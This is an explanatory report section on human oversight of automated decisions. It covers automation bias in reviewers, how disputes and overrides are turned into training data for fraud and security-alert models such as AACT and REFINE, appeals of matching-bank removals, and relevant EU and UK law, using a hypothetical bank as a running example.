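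### Recording a judgment before seeing the answer

One remedy is to hide the system's answer until the reviewer has recorded their own. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this on 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students. Each person classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI that was supposedly 96% accurate. But its suggestions were right for 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half the participants saw the suggestion first. The others gave their own answer first and could revise it after seeing the suggestion.

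Accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, and judging first did not help overall. In the last block, the people who judged first did worse, with 52% correct against 65%. Each group had 24 people and scores varied widely, so a gap of that size could easily be chance and is weak evidence that judging first does harm. But the results don't support the idea that judging first makes people better at catching a failing system.

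The answers people gave before seeing the AI's suggestion did not get significantly worse as the AI deteriorated, so many people must have reached the right answer and then abandoned it. Their confidence in their first answers fell faster than their trust in the AI, so Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggested that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the system. Only six of the 48 said without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 said so when asked directly.

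This result is discouraging for decisions but fairly encouraging for training data. If the software stores both answers, the organisation keeps a label that the system's suggestion on that case did not influence, whichever answer it acts on. It also learns which cases reviewers changed their minds about. The first answer is still not fully independent, because a reviewer at the bank knows that every payment in the queue was flagged. Mixing in randomly audited payments without identifying them would make that clue much weaker.

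Seeing the AI's answer first can help reviewers when the AI is good. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, had 70 US physicians work through written cases with a customised GPT-4. Physicians averaged 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when they went first, compared with 75% with conventional resources alone. The difference between the two orders was not significant, but the trial was too small to detect a difference of that size reliably. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher than those who went first. The AI alone did at least as well as the physicians it was helping, so being drawn towards its answers mostly improved their scores, whereas it had the opposite effect in the later blocks of the heart-sound experiment.

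Everett and colleagues also found that the AI anchored on the physician's diagnoses. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 3% of the time when the AI answered first, and 48% of the time when it had already been given them. Because this kind of agreement is poor confirmation, a team that wants a second opinion from a language model should have it answer before it receives the reviewer's notes. Otherwise, the stored labels will include many cases that appear to have been checked twice but had no independent second check.

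Besides changing the order, other options are to show reviewers what the model based its answer on and to train them to evaluate it. Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines*, describes a trial led by Jabbour in which the diagnostic accuracy of 457 clinicians fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw systematically biased predictions. Highlighting the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had used recovered little of the loss. In a second trial, by Qazi and colleagues, 44 physicians took a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its answers. Those who then had access to advice with errors in three of six cases averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those with accurate advice. Since everyone took the course, the trial cannot show how much it helped, but it did not fully protect physicians from wrong advice.

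Some evidence supports simply warning reviewers that the AI can make mistakes. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants who had been warned were less inclined to adopt the AI's bias. Afterwards, 93% of them reported noticing errors, compared with 82% of those who had not been warned, but the two groups' estimates of how often the AI erred did not differ significantly.

### Approve buttons and required labels

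Many review screens show a proposed answer with one button to approve it and another to reject it. This is fast, but it makes agreement the easiest response. When there are more than two possible answers, a rejection also doesn't identify the correct one. If a security analyst rejects "true positive", the correct classification might be a false positive or informational activity, so the model has no correct label to train on.

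An alternative to approve and reject buttons is to make the reviewer choose a label every time. *Project KALEIDOSCOPE* (Tan, Jaggi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool with this design, which Singapore's government technology agency uses to evaluate chatbots. A language model proposes a label and highlights the relevant passages. Reviewers then have to pick a label from the scoring guide, even when they agree with the model. Tan and colleagues intended this to reduce automation bias (over-reliance on automated advice), but they did not compare the two designs. Their pilot had eight users and produced about 40 human-reviewed outputs.

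Requiring reviewers to choose a label probably helps, but only a little. Choosing takes about the same effort whether or not the reviewer agrees with the machine, and it always yields a complete answer. But the reviewer still sees the machine's suggestion, which can influence the choice. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* cites experiments by Fysh and Bindemann in which people had to decide whether two photographs showed the same person. Labels next to the photographs, such as "same" or "different", changed their accuracy. Requiring a choice while hiding the suggestion would address both the uneven effort and the suggestion's influence, but it would lose the time that the suggestion was meant to save.

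### When disputing takes more work than agreeing

Beck and colleagues tested what happens when rejecting an answer requires an extra step. They recruited 2,784 US crowdworkers to check greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Each person saw ten tables, each with a statement such as "the 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and marked the figure correct or incorrect. Scopes are the standard categories of a company's emissions. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves to control the errors.

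They varied three things at random, and every combination occurred, which made eight conditions:

- Half of the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they marked a suggestion wrong. The others only had to mark it.
- The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong.
- Half could win a bonus of £0.75, on top of a payment of £1.95, if they were among the most accurate 10%.

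Only the last seven tables counted towards the results. Four of them had wrong suggestions and three had right ones.

People who had to enter a value made fewer corrections. They accepted more wrong suggestions but rejected fewer right ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but a regression that accounted for differences between participants showed no change in accuracy. The requirement therefore changed the kind of mistake people made without measurably reducing their accuracy, although Beck and colleagues present it mainly as something that discouraged people from engaging with errors.

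Whether an extra step lowers the overall error rate, however, depends on how often the suggestions are wrong. Suppose the step raises undercorrection by 2 percentage points and lowers overcorrection by 5. In the experiment, with four wrong suggestions for every three right ones, the overall error rate would fall by (3 × 5 − 4 × 2) / 7 = 1 percentage point. At the bank, where 80% of flags are wrong, it would rise by 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 5 = 0.6 percentage points.

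The bonus had no meaningful effect on any measure. Participants may already have been doing their best, or they may have thought a one-in-ten chance of £0.75 too small to bother with. The errors they missed make the first explanation more likely. They caught 82% of suggestions with a mistyped or invented figure and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke a rule about which emissions count, and a bonus does little to help a reviewer who does not understand the rule. The first three suggestions made no difference either, which is surprising because Dratsch and colleagues deliberately used early correct answers to build trust. But their experiment did not test whether the early answers mattered, and its participants saw ten in a row.

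### The price of a reason

A dispute is much more useful for training if the reviewer explains it. "Cardholder confirmed the purchase" is strong evidence that a payment is genuine, while "not enough to go on" mostly reflects the reviewer's standard. Without the reasons, both are just dismissals. But asking for a reason adds work only to disputes, as the required value did in the experiment. Beck and colleagues did not test written reasons, so this comparison is an inference, but typing a reason is hardly less effort than copying a number from a table.

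When most flags are wrong, even a small drop in disputes can make the fraud labels much less accurate. In a typical month the bank's reviewers dismiss 1,560 flags, 1,520 of them correctly. Suppose reviewers must give a reason for each dismissal, and in 5% of those cases they click "fraud" instead. The number of payments labeled as fraud rises from 440 to 518, and the number of genuine payments among them rises from 80 to 156. The share of fraud labels that are wrong therefore rises from 18% to 30%. The lost disputes are also unlikely to be a random sample, because tired or unsure reviewers have the most to gain from skipping the form.

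Beck and colleagues recommend having one group judge whether suggestions are correct and another fix the ones the first group rejects. Reviewers could also give a reason with every verdict, so that neither accepting nor rejecting is easier, though this could double the time per case. It would take less time to ask for reasons on a random sample of both kinds of verdict, after the reviewer has submitted them. None of these methods has had a controlled test in a working review queue.

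Fear of liability may also discourage reviewers from rejecting the machine's answer. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) cites US experiments in which lay jurors were more likely to hold physicians liable for rejecting an AI's recommendation. A doctor who knows this has a reason to accept advice that seems wrong, and the record would then contain a confirmation that the doctor didn't believe.

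### Which reviewers catch the errors

In the emissions experiment, attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographic characteristics did. About 1,200 participants had answered questions about AI and automation at least a week earlier, in what looked like an unrelated survey. Those with more favourable views accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate, even after adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. Sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct suggestions. They were more accurate partly because four of the seven suggestions were wrong. If the system were right 95% of the time, sceptics could easily reject more correct suggestions than wrong ones.

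The teachers' experiment suggests something similar. The extra deference to harsh AI grades appeared among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or described themselves as good with technology, and was close to zero among older teachers and those less at ease with technology. The differences between groups were uncertain, so they are a poor basis for choosing reviewers, but they count against the assumption that technically confident staff will supervise a system best.

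Reviewers also vary in ability. In *The influence of face recognition ability and race*, Dobolyi, Greenspan and colleagues (2026) gave nearly 4,000 people a standard face-recognition test and compared their judgments of how similar faces looked with those of six algorithms. The people who scored highest on the test agreed with the algorithms most, according to CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026). Agreement sometimes also depended on whether the faces were Black or white, and this pattern differed between algorithms. Dobolyi concluded that an organisation needs to measure each reviewer's ability, just as it measures a model's.

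The study measured judgments of similarity, and its participants were not reviewing matches flagged by a system, so it does not show that strong recognisers catch more false matches. It does make agreement harder to use as a warning sign, because a reviewer who almost always agrees with the system may be deferring to it, or may be very good at the task and reach the same answers independently. The logs look the same in both cases, but an organisation can tell them apart by slipping in cases with known answers that the system gets wrong, or by hiding the system's answer on a random share of cases to see whether the reviewer's verdicts change.

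### Whether overrides improve decisions

All of these experiments planted the errors or knew the right answers in advance. In real work, an override might rescue a bad decision or spoil a good one. For a yes-or-no decision the arithmetic is simple, because an override replaces one answer with its opposite and exactly one of them is right. If a share q of the overrides are correct, then n overrides change the number of correct decisions by

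n × q − n × (1 − q) = n × (2q − 1)

Overrides therefore help only when q is above one half, but a q above one half does not by itself show skill. The bank's reviewers would be right 80% of the time if they dismissed flags at random. They are actually right in 1,520 of 1,560 dismissals, or 97%, and their judgment accounts for the difference.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied workers who screened calls to a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A tool gave each call a risk score, and the workers decided whether to open an investigation. For a time, a technical fault fed wrong inputs into the tool, so some of the scores it displayed were wrong. The researchers later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. The workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score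 was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

Bail judges did much worse. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain a defendant before trial. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and 10% did better. Most of the judges who did worse made overrides that were no better than random.

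These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the two research teams asked different questions. De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether people follow a recommendation less often when it is wrong. Workers could pass that test and still override many good scores. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang asked whether the overrides led to better outcomes than the algorithm would have, which is a harder test.

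The errors differed too. A score based on faulty inputs can conflict with facts the worker has at hand, such as a family's history in the county's records or what the caller has just said. The bail algorithm, by contrast, was working as designed, so a judge could improve on it only by using relevant information it lacked or by weighing the same facts better.

Private information, meaning whatever the person knows and the system does not, can help. Agarwal and colleagues found that giving radiologists contextual information about the patient improved their performance on average, whereas giving them the AI's predictions did not. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang offer suggestive evidence that the successful judges made more use of relevant private information and reacted less strongly to highly salient events. Extra information is evidently not enough, since every judge gets information in court that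 the algorithm lacks, and most judges still did worse than the algorithm.

The measures of success also have different weaknesses. The hotline study used the recalculated score as its standard, but that score is a prediction and does not show whether a child came to harm. The bail study used actual misconduct before trial, such as failing to appear in court, which is unobserved for defendants whom a judge detained because of selective labels. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang got round this by using the near-random assignment of cases to lenient and strict judges, much as the bank could use differences between North and South. Their measure would still count against a judge who knowingly accepted a higher risk for some other reason, such as keeping a parent with young children.

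Even a good override can make the training data worse if it rests on information the model doesn't have. A hotline worker may hear fear in one caller's voice and rightly investigate that call but not another with the same database record. The model then receives opposite labels for cases that look identical. It can learn from the difference only if somebody records what the worker heard, and that again makes overriding the score more work than agreeing with it.

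## How disputes become training data and change the model

When a reviewer at the hypothetical bank clicks "not fraud", that closes one case. The click affects later payments only if software turns it into a training example with three parts: the payment details the model received, a target (the answer the model should have given) and a weight (how much that answer counts in training). The same 1,560 dismissals a month can produce quite different models depending on how these parts are chosen.

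### From verdict to training example

Training adjusts a model to minimise the sum of its errors, each multiplied by a weight:

total error = sum of w × error(y, p)

Here y is the target, 1 for fraud and 0 for genuine, p is the model's estimate and w is the weight. If the model can't tell a group of payments apart, its best estimate for all of them, under the usual measure of error, is the weighted share of frauds:

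p = (sum of w × y) / (sum of w)

Suppose reviewers looked at a group of similar payments, confirmed 10 as fraud and dismissed 30. With equal weights, the model learns a fraud probability of 10/40, or 25%. If the bank doubts its dismissals and halves their weight, the model learns 10/25, or 40%. Lowering the weight to reflect doubt therefore raises the score of every similar payment, and some of them will now cross the threshold.

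These are plausible starting points for the bank, though they rest on judgment rather than on an experiment:

| Outcome | Possible target | Weight | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | Fraud (1) | Full | If the reviewer simply accepted the flag, the model learns its own answer |
| Dismissed | Genuine (0) | Full if there is evidence, such as a call to the cardholder; lower if the reviewer only lacked proof | "Not proven" turns into "genuine" |
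| Recategorised | The new category | Full, if the model has that category | A yes-or-no model has to force the case onto one side |
| Undecided | None until more evidence arrives | Zero for now | Counting it as genuine teaches the model that hard cases are safe |
| Ignored | None | Zero | An overloaded queue looks like a run of dismissals |

Giving undecided payments a target of 0.5 would pull the scores of similar payments towards 50%, although only 20% of the bank's flags are fraudulent. Leaving them out also causes a problem, because the model then trains on easier cases than it will score in use.

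Ignored flags need their own code in the database. Ndichu and colleagues treat "no decision" as a separate outcome and measure how often it happens, since a rising share of uninvestigated alerts is one sign of an overworked team. (Methods for cleaning ignored or doubtful feedback belong with those for combining reviewers' labels.)

Even a clear dismissal can have several causes. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) sorts security alerts that need no action into four groups: suspicious but expected behaviour, a flawed detection rule, faulty data and insufficient evidence. Only alerts in the first group are straightforward training examples. An engineer has to rewrite a flawed rule, and faulty data requires a repair to the data feed. If alerts with these two causes go into training as "benign", the model may learn to trust activity that happened to set off a bad rule.

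These distinctions are harder to learn than the basic one. Wei and colleagues built a system of cooperating language models and measured it with F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. The system scored 0.78 on alerts that needed action and 0.86 on the rest, but averaged 0.69 across the four groups.

### What the record has to keep

A database that stores only the payment and the final label can't support most of these choices. The bank would need to keep at least:

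- The reviewer, or a permanent code for that person. Otherwise nobody can find out later that one reviewer confirms far more flags than a colleague with similar cases.
- The times of the flag, the verdict and any later correction.
- The version of the written rules that the reviewer applied. A label can be right under last year's policy and wrong under this year's.
- The model version and the score, with a note of whether the reviewer saw the score before deciding.
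- The reason and the evidence behind it.
- The probability with which the bank selected the case for review, which the earlier estimates of missed fraud depend on.

Corrections should add to a flag's history instead of overwriting it. According to *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025), Sophos, a security company that handles alerts for many customers, stores every label an alert has received. Wei and colleagues go further and record each step of an investigation, including the analyst's searches and their results.

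The time of each label matters because a model being tested could otherwise learn from labels that did not exist yet. If an alert arrived at 10:00 and an analyst labeled it at 10:12, a fair test of how the system would have handled a second alert at 10:05 must leave that label out. At Sophos, the middle 90% of triage times ran from 1 to 16 minutes, and Turcotte and colleagues built such a delay into their test on public data. Without the delay, their results would have looked better than a live system could achieve.

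### Quick verdicts and late complaints

In card fraud the delays are much longer, because cardholders' complaints can arrive weeks after investigators' verdicts. After a set period, the card company assumes that every payment without a complaint was genuine. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015) studied how to train on both investigators' verdicts and these later labels in *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information*. Later work, including the experiments by Carcillo and colleagues, followed their approach.

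They replayed two sets of real European card transactions, one of 136 days from 2013 and 2014 and another from the summer and autumn of 2014. On each simulated day:

1. The system sent its 100 riskiest transactions to investigators, whose verdicts came back at once.
2. All labels for the transactions of seven days earlier arrived.
3. One model learned from the 700 verdicts of the past seven days, and another from 16 days of older, fully labeled transactions.
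4. The system averaged the two models' fraud probabilities and used the result to rank the next day's transactions.

The model trained on late labels might give a payment a 0.9 probability of fraud because similar payments were often fraudulent last month. If the model trained on verdicts gives it 0.3 because investigators have been clearing such payments all week, the combined score is 0.6.

The obvious alternative is to put all the labels together and train one model. The table gives the average share of the 100 daily alerts that were fraudulent:

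| Training method | 2013 data | 2014 data |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators' verdicts only | 0.609 | 0.596 |
| Late labels only | 0.540 | 0.549 |
| Both pooled in one model | 0.563 | 0.559 |
| Two models, scores averaged | 0.697 | 0.657 |

Averaging two models found about 10 to 13 more frauds in every 100 checks than pooling did. Pooling even did worse than using the 700 verdicts alone.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues attribute this mainly to how few recent verdicts there were relative to older transactions. In the 2013 data, the pooled model was trained on 700 recent verdicts and roughly 2.6 million older transactions. Each of its 100 decision trees used every known fraud and an equally large random sample of genuine transactions, a common way to handle rare frauds. Investigators had dismissed about 300 of the 700 alerts as genuine, and by these figures the average tree would have included fewer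 than one of those 300. Every tree kept all the confirmed frauds, so the labels that pooling discarded were mostly the disputes, cases where the system had just been wrong.

The age of the labels also matters, because fraudsters change their methods and customers change their habits, a process called concept drift. *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, a later study of more than 75 million transactions by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, joined months from different times of year to create sudden changes. The share of checked cards that were fraudulent fell by 7.7% with the combined method and by 12.5% with late labels only.

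The two sets of labels also cover different transactions. Verdicts exist only for payments that already looked suspicious, so a model trained on them learns to separate fraud from legitimate payments that look suspicious. In the later study, this model did that well but was by far the worst at ranking all transactions, most of which look nothing like those that trigger alerts.

Inverse-probability weighting helps the bank estimate missed frauds, but it can make a model worse when used in training. When Dal Pozzolo and colleagues used it to correct for that selection in the verdict-only model, the model's alerts became less precise. The riskiest transactions have the highest chance of review, so the correction gives the least weight to the examples most like the ones investigators need to find.

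Giving the two models equal shares was close to ideal. When the researchers tried nine shares each day and picked the best in hindsight, the verdict model's share averaged about 0.52, with very little gain over an equal split.

The delays in these experiments were assumptions. The later study used 7 and 15 days, and gives a month as an example of how long labels can take in practice. The experiments also assumed that investigators' verdicts were correct. Under this design, half of each score depends on a few hundred recent verdicts, so a week of careless or unusually strict reviewing would affect the score much more than it would affect a pooled model's.

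### AACT: yesterday's verdicts as today's evidence

AACT, the system that Turcotte and colleagues built at Sophos, responds to verdicts faster still, because it doesn't have to wait for retraining. It predicts whether an analyst would open an investigation into an alert, and closes the alert if the probability is low enough. Much of its evidence consists of what analysts did with similar alerts:

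investigation rate = alerts of this type that analysts investigated / alerts of this type that analysts resolved

The software calculates these rates over the past 1, 7 and 30 days, for the individual customer and for all customers. It does the same for particular users, machines and other items named in the alert. If a customer's analysts resolved 40 alerts of one type last week and investigated two, the weekly rate is 5%. If they then investigate the next five, the rate rises to 7/45, or about 16%. The counts update within five minutes, so a change in analysts' behaviour alters scores the same day, even though the model's settings stay fixed. Unresolved alerts don't count as dismissals.

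One weakness in the arithmetic is that the software gives a new type of alert, which has no history, a rate of 0, the same as a type that analysts always dismiss. The model can still tell the two apart using other inputs, such as the time since the type last appeared. Turcotte and colleagues mention that a statistical prior, which would start each new type at a sensible average, might be better.

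Over six months, AACT handled about 3.1 million live alerts and closed 61% of them. It mistakenly closed 1.36% of the alerts worth investigating (its false negative rate), or less than one alert per customer per week.

To stop the model from learning from its own decisions, the team removes the alerts the model closed from the training data. In one six-month dataset, this left 474,034 of 1,202,868 alerts. The team also sends analysts a sample of the alerts that AACT would have closed, with every alert type represented equally. The sample provides varied training examples and a running check on mistakes. Because it over-represents rare types, the results must be weighted, as in the bank's audits, to estimate the overall error rate.

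Almost all the missed alerts belonged to attacks that set off other alerts, which AACT did pass on. In two cases it missed the whole incident, and Turcotte and colleagues traced both to alerts that analysts had labeled wrongly. Customers report most such mistakes and analysts correct them, usually before the next retraining, but the live counts take in a wrong verdict within minutes, as quickly as a correct one.

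When they wrote, Turcotte and colleagues planned to give experienced analysts' labels more weight, and to trust a pattern more if several analysts had judged it the same way than if only one had judged it. The 1.36% also depends on analysts' verdicts on the sampled alerts, so it leaves out any threat the analysts would have dismissed too.

### REFINE: rewriting the instructions

Chen, Long and Wang (2026), in *REFINE*, leave the model's weights alone and change its written instructions. A language model reads each alert, can look up information about the machines and files involved, and decides whether to close the alert or pass it to a person. It follows a document that the researchers call a skill, which sets out principles, a procedure, lessons from past cases and exceptions. Analysts' past decisions determine how the document changes:

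1. A language model reads 100 past alerts with the analysts' decisions and writes a first version of the skill.
2. The system tries the skill on batches of five alerts, giving priority to threats it missed, then to false alarms.
3. A language model revises the skill in the light of the mistakes, up to three times per batch. The system keeps a revision only if it catches at least as many of the batch's threats and improves something.
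4. The system tests promising versions on all 100 alerts. Only versions that catch every threat are eligible for release, and the most accurate of these wins.

The last step is a gate with no tolerance for misses. In symbols, where S is the skill:

choose S to maximise accuracy(S), subject to recall(S) = 1

If no version passes, the system releases none and people continue to handle the alerts. In one run on alerts about stolen credentials, the first version caught all eight threats but was only 56% accurate, because it escalated almost half of the harmless alerts. Adding a rule about trusted software raised accuracy to 86%, but that version missed two threats. A later version reached 94% but still missed one, so the gate rejected it in favour of a version that was 91% accurate and missed none.

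After release, staff check a sample of the alerts that the system has closed. One missed threat, or a statistically significant fall in accuracy, sets off a new round of revision. Each round uses a new set of recent alerts instead of adding to the old set. Chen and colleagues reasonably argue that old examples would hold the skill to an outdated standard, since an internet address that once signalled an attack may be harmless to the company after its firewall blocks it. But a rare kind of attack can drop out of the set merely because it hasn't happened recently.

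Chen and Long work at Baidu, and the team tested REFINE on real alerts from a large company's security centre. The four scenarios were phishing emails, suspicious programs running on a machine, attempts to steal stored credentials, and signs of an infected machine contacting its controller. Each skill learned from 100 alerts and then faced 150 later ones. The figures are averages over three runs, and the last column follows from the reported accuracy and recall:

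| Scenario | Threats among the 150 later alerts | Recall | Accuracy | Harmless alerts closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 66 | 1.000 | 0.630 | 34% |
| Suspicious programs | 60 | 0.807 | 0.777 | 76% |
| Stolen credentials | 19 | 1.000 | 0.537 | 47% |
| Contact with a controller | 5 | 1.000 | 0.983 | 98% |

All four skills had caught every threat in the first 100 alerts, so the 0.807, or about 12 missed threats out of 60, shows that passing the gate doesn't guarantee future performance. Two other methods of improving instructions did much worse there, scoring 0.49 and 0.58, but the same language model scored 0.773 without any skill.

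The perfect scores are not equally strong evidence. A system that caught only 55% of threats would still have a one-in-twenty chance of catching all five in the last scenario, whereas 66 out of 66 is fairly solid evidence. Greater safety also meant much less automation. On stolen credentials, REFINE missed none of the 19 threats but closed only 47% of harmless alerts, while a rival method called ACE closed about 80% and missed one or two threats on average. REFINE's figure was low largely because nearly 88% of the harmless alerts in the later period came from new programs in the company that the skill had never encountered.

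A more basic limitation is that the gate counts an alert as a threat only if an analyst escalated it. If an analyst dismissed a real attack, the attack is labeled harmless, and a skill that closes it still has a recall of 1. Worse, a skill that catches it loses accuracy, so the selection process penalizes the better version.

Mistaken escalations have an outsized effect too. If ten analysts each review an identical-looking alert, and nine dismiss it while one escalates it, an ordinary model would learn a 10% probability of escalation. REFINE has to escalate all ten, because closing them would miss the one labelled a threat. When analysts disagree, the gate therefore adopts the most cautious analyst's standard. Chen and colleagues regard such disagreement as a legitimate difference in judgment rather than error, and they present the skill as a way to merge individual standards into one. But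 with a rule this strict, the merged standard is unlikely to be the one most analysts use.

### Testing a new version and going back

A new version of the bank's model is hard to test before release. For example, the old and new models might each flag 2,000 of last month's payments, with 1,700 in common. Reviewers have already judged the 300 that only the old model flagged, but not the 300 that only the new model flagged. If the bank assumes those unreviewed payments are legitimate, it will count every additional fraud the new model finds as a false alarm.

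The bank could have reviewers judge all 600 flags in random order, without knowing which model raised each one. If they find 20 frauds among the old model's 300 and 30 among the new model's, the new model leads by 10. The standard deviation of that difference is about the square root of 20 + 30, or 7, so the lead could easily be luck. One month is often too short to establish a small improvement.

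An average can also hide a serious loss, for example if the new model catches more large frauds but stops catching stolen cards that thieves test with small purchases. A sensible test therefore sets a minimum performance for each important type of case. REFINE's gate is an extreme version of this, and REFINE's results suggest testing on later cases than those used for training, as Turcotte and colleagues did.

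Going back to an earlier version involves dealing with the data collected under the bad one as well as reloading the old model. Suppose the bank releases a bad model on Monday and withdraws it on Friday. The old model returns with its old threshold, but the week's verdicts remain in the database. Reviewers reached them on a different selection of payments and with misleading scores on the screen. If the records include the model version, engineers can find those labels and either exclude them or have them rechecked. A system like AACT would also need to recalculate its counts, since they change the live scores without retraining. Written instructions are easier to inspect. REFINE's final skills were between 4,100 and 7,600 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, short enough for staff to read and correct by hand.

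### Appeals that fix the post but not the system

Some disputes succeed without changing the automated system. In September 2020, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon of police officers beating someone with batons. Sixteen months later, Meta's software removed it because it matched an image in a Media Matching Service bank. These banks hold images that human reviewers have judged to break the rules, and the software can automatically remove copies.

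The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, found in a September 2022 ruling that 215 users had appealed against removals of the cartoon and that 98% of those appeals, about 211, had succeeded. Yet Meta left the image in the bank until the case reached the Board, so new copies could still be removed.

When the hypothetical bank mislabels one payment, thousands of other examples dilute the error, but in a matching bank a single entry determines what happens to every copy, including posts more than a year old. Because one entry causes the error, deleting it stops the error completely. Meta lacked a link between the appeals and the entry that had caused the removals.

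The Board recommended that Meta reassess any banked image that draws many appeals, a high share of them successful, set time limits for removing wrongly banked images, and publish error rates for the banks. To start, Meta would only need to count the successful appeals for each entry. This count is less useful for errors that few people appeal. In a trained model, no single entry is responsible for an error, so engineers would have to look for groups of similar cases with high reversal rates.

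### What the law requires

European and British law gives people several ways to challenge an automated decision, but it specifies much less about what should happen to the system afterwards.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. When a company relies on a contract or consent to make such a decision, the person affected can obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the result. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The European Commission proposed new wording for Article 22 in November 2025.

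The UK has already replaced its version with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, which took effect on 5 February 2026 under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new articles allow more automated decisions than before, with tighter limits for sensitive data. People must still be able to learn about a significant decision, respond to it, obtain human intervention and contest it. A decision counts as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", and a reviewer who approves every output may not meet that test.

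Both laws also require personal data to be accurate and let people have errors in it corrected. If the bank has mistakenly recorded a customer's payment as fraud, the customer can ask the bank to correct the record. This right doesn't create a general duty to retrain every model trained on that record.

The EU's Digital Services Act has applied in full to online platforms since February 2024. It requires platforms above a certain size to let users complain for at least six months after a moderation decision, and to reverse the decision promptly if the complaint gives sufficient grounds. They can't decide complaints by automated means alone, and they must publish indicators of the accuracy and error rates of their automated moderation. The very largest platforms must also assess and reduce wider risks, which can include adapting their algorithms, but the Act doesn't require any platform to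 change a classifier or a matching bank after a successful complaint.

The EU's AI Act deals more closely with feedback. Providers must design the systems it classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them, guard against over-reliance, and override or reverse their output. If such a system continues to learn after release, its provider must reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will feed into its later operation. A provider that has reason to think a high-risk system breaks the Act's requirements must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, but one overturned decision would rarely prove such a breach.

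The Act lists credit scoring as high-risk but expressly excludes AI for detecting financial fraud, so these duties probably wouldn't apply to the bank's payment model. The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council agreed to delay them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

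The UK comes closest to having a rule about learning from disputes. The regulator Ofcom has issued codes of practice on illegal content under the Online Safety Act 2023. When a platform reverses a removal on appeal, the codes recommend that it restore the content, adjust its guidance to moderators if needed to avoid similar errors, and, where possible, prevent its automated tools from taking the same content down again. Platforms that follow the codes count as complying with their duties, though they may comply in other ways. The recommendation on automated tools covers only repeats of the same content, so a platform could satisfy it with a list of exceptions while its classifier kept making the same mistake about similar posts.

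## How much reviewers disagree, and how workflows reduce it

Reviewers disagree for other reasons besides slips and differing standards. To reduce contradictory labels, an organisation has to identify the cause of the disagreement, because a remedy for one cause often doesn't fix another.

### Five causes

Suppose two reviewers at the hypothetical bank reach opposite verdicts on a large payment to an electronics shop abroad. There are several possible reasons:

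- One of them made a slip, such as misreading the date of the cardholder's last trip.
- One had information the other lacked, having found a note that the customer was going on holiday.
- The rules are unclear. They tell reviewers to confirm fraud when spending is "out of character", and the two read that phrase differently.
- They differ in severity. Both put the chance of fraud at 60%, but one confirms anything above 50% and the other waits for 80%.
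- Their values conflict. One thinks that stranding a traveller without a card is worse than losing the money, and the other does not.

Reviewers may disagree because some are stricter than others or because their values conflict, and the two can look identical in the records. The bank can end a disagreement over strictness by setting a threshold. It can also make reviewers with conflicting values follow the same threshold, but they will still disagree about whether it is right, and someone with authority over the policy has to choose.

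Reviewers can miss information that is available to them. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, gave 12 analysts six real cases from the analysts' own security centre. The analysts correctly separated real threats from false alarms in 83% of their answers, but only 39% of their explanations gave the actual cause. Some complained of missing information, although the researchers had given them all the tools they needed to find it. The gap between verdicts and explanations also means that agreement can be fragile, because two analysts who both write "false alarm" for incompatible reasons may well disagree about the next alert.

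Some disagreements come from specific faults in the labelling rules. *Developing and Refining a Multidimensional Taxonomy of Explanation Needs in App Reviews*, a 2026 study of how people categorise app users' comments, traced disagreements over 104 reviews to overlapping definitions, vague boundaries, inconsistent use of catch-all categories and different ideas about which part of the app a comment concerned. Editing the written rules could fix most of these problems.

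### Level, pattern and occasion noise

In their book *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein use the term "system noise" for unwanted variation in the judgments that people in one organisation make about the same cases. It has three parts:

- Level noise is variation between people's averages. A strict reviewer gives higher estimates of fraud across the board.
- Stable pattern noise is variation in how people respond to particular cases. A reviewer may be lenient in general but suspicious of electronics shops.
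- Occasion noise is variation in one person's judgments of the same case at different times, perhaps because of tiredness or the case that came just before.

Each part is a standard deviation, and their squares add up:

system noise² = level noise² + stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

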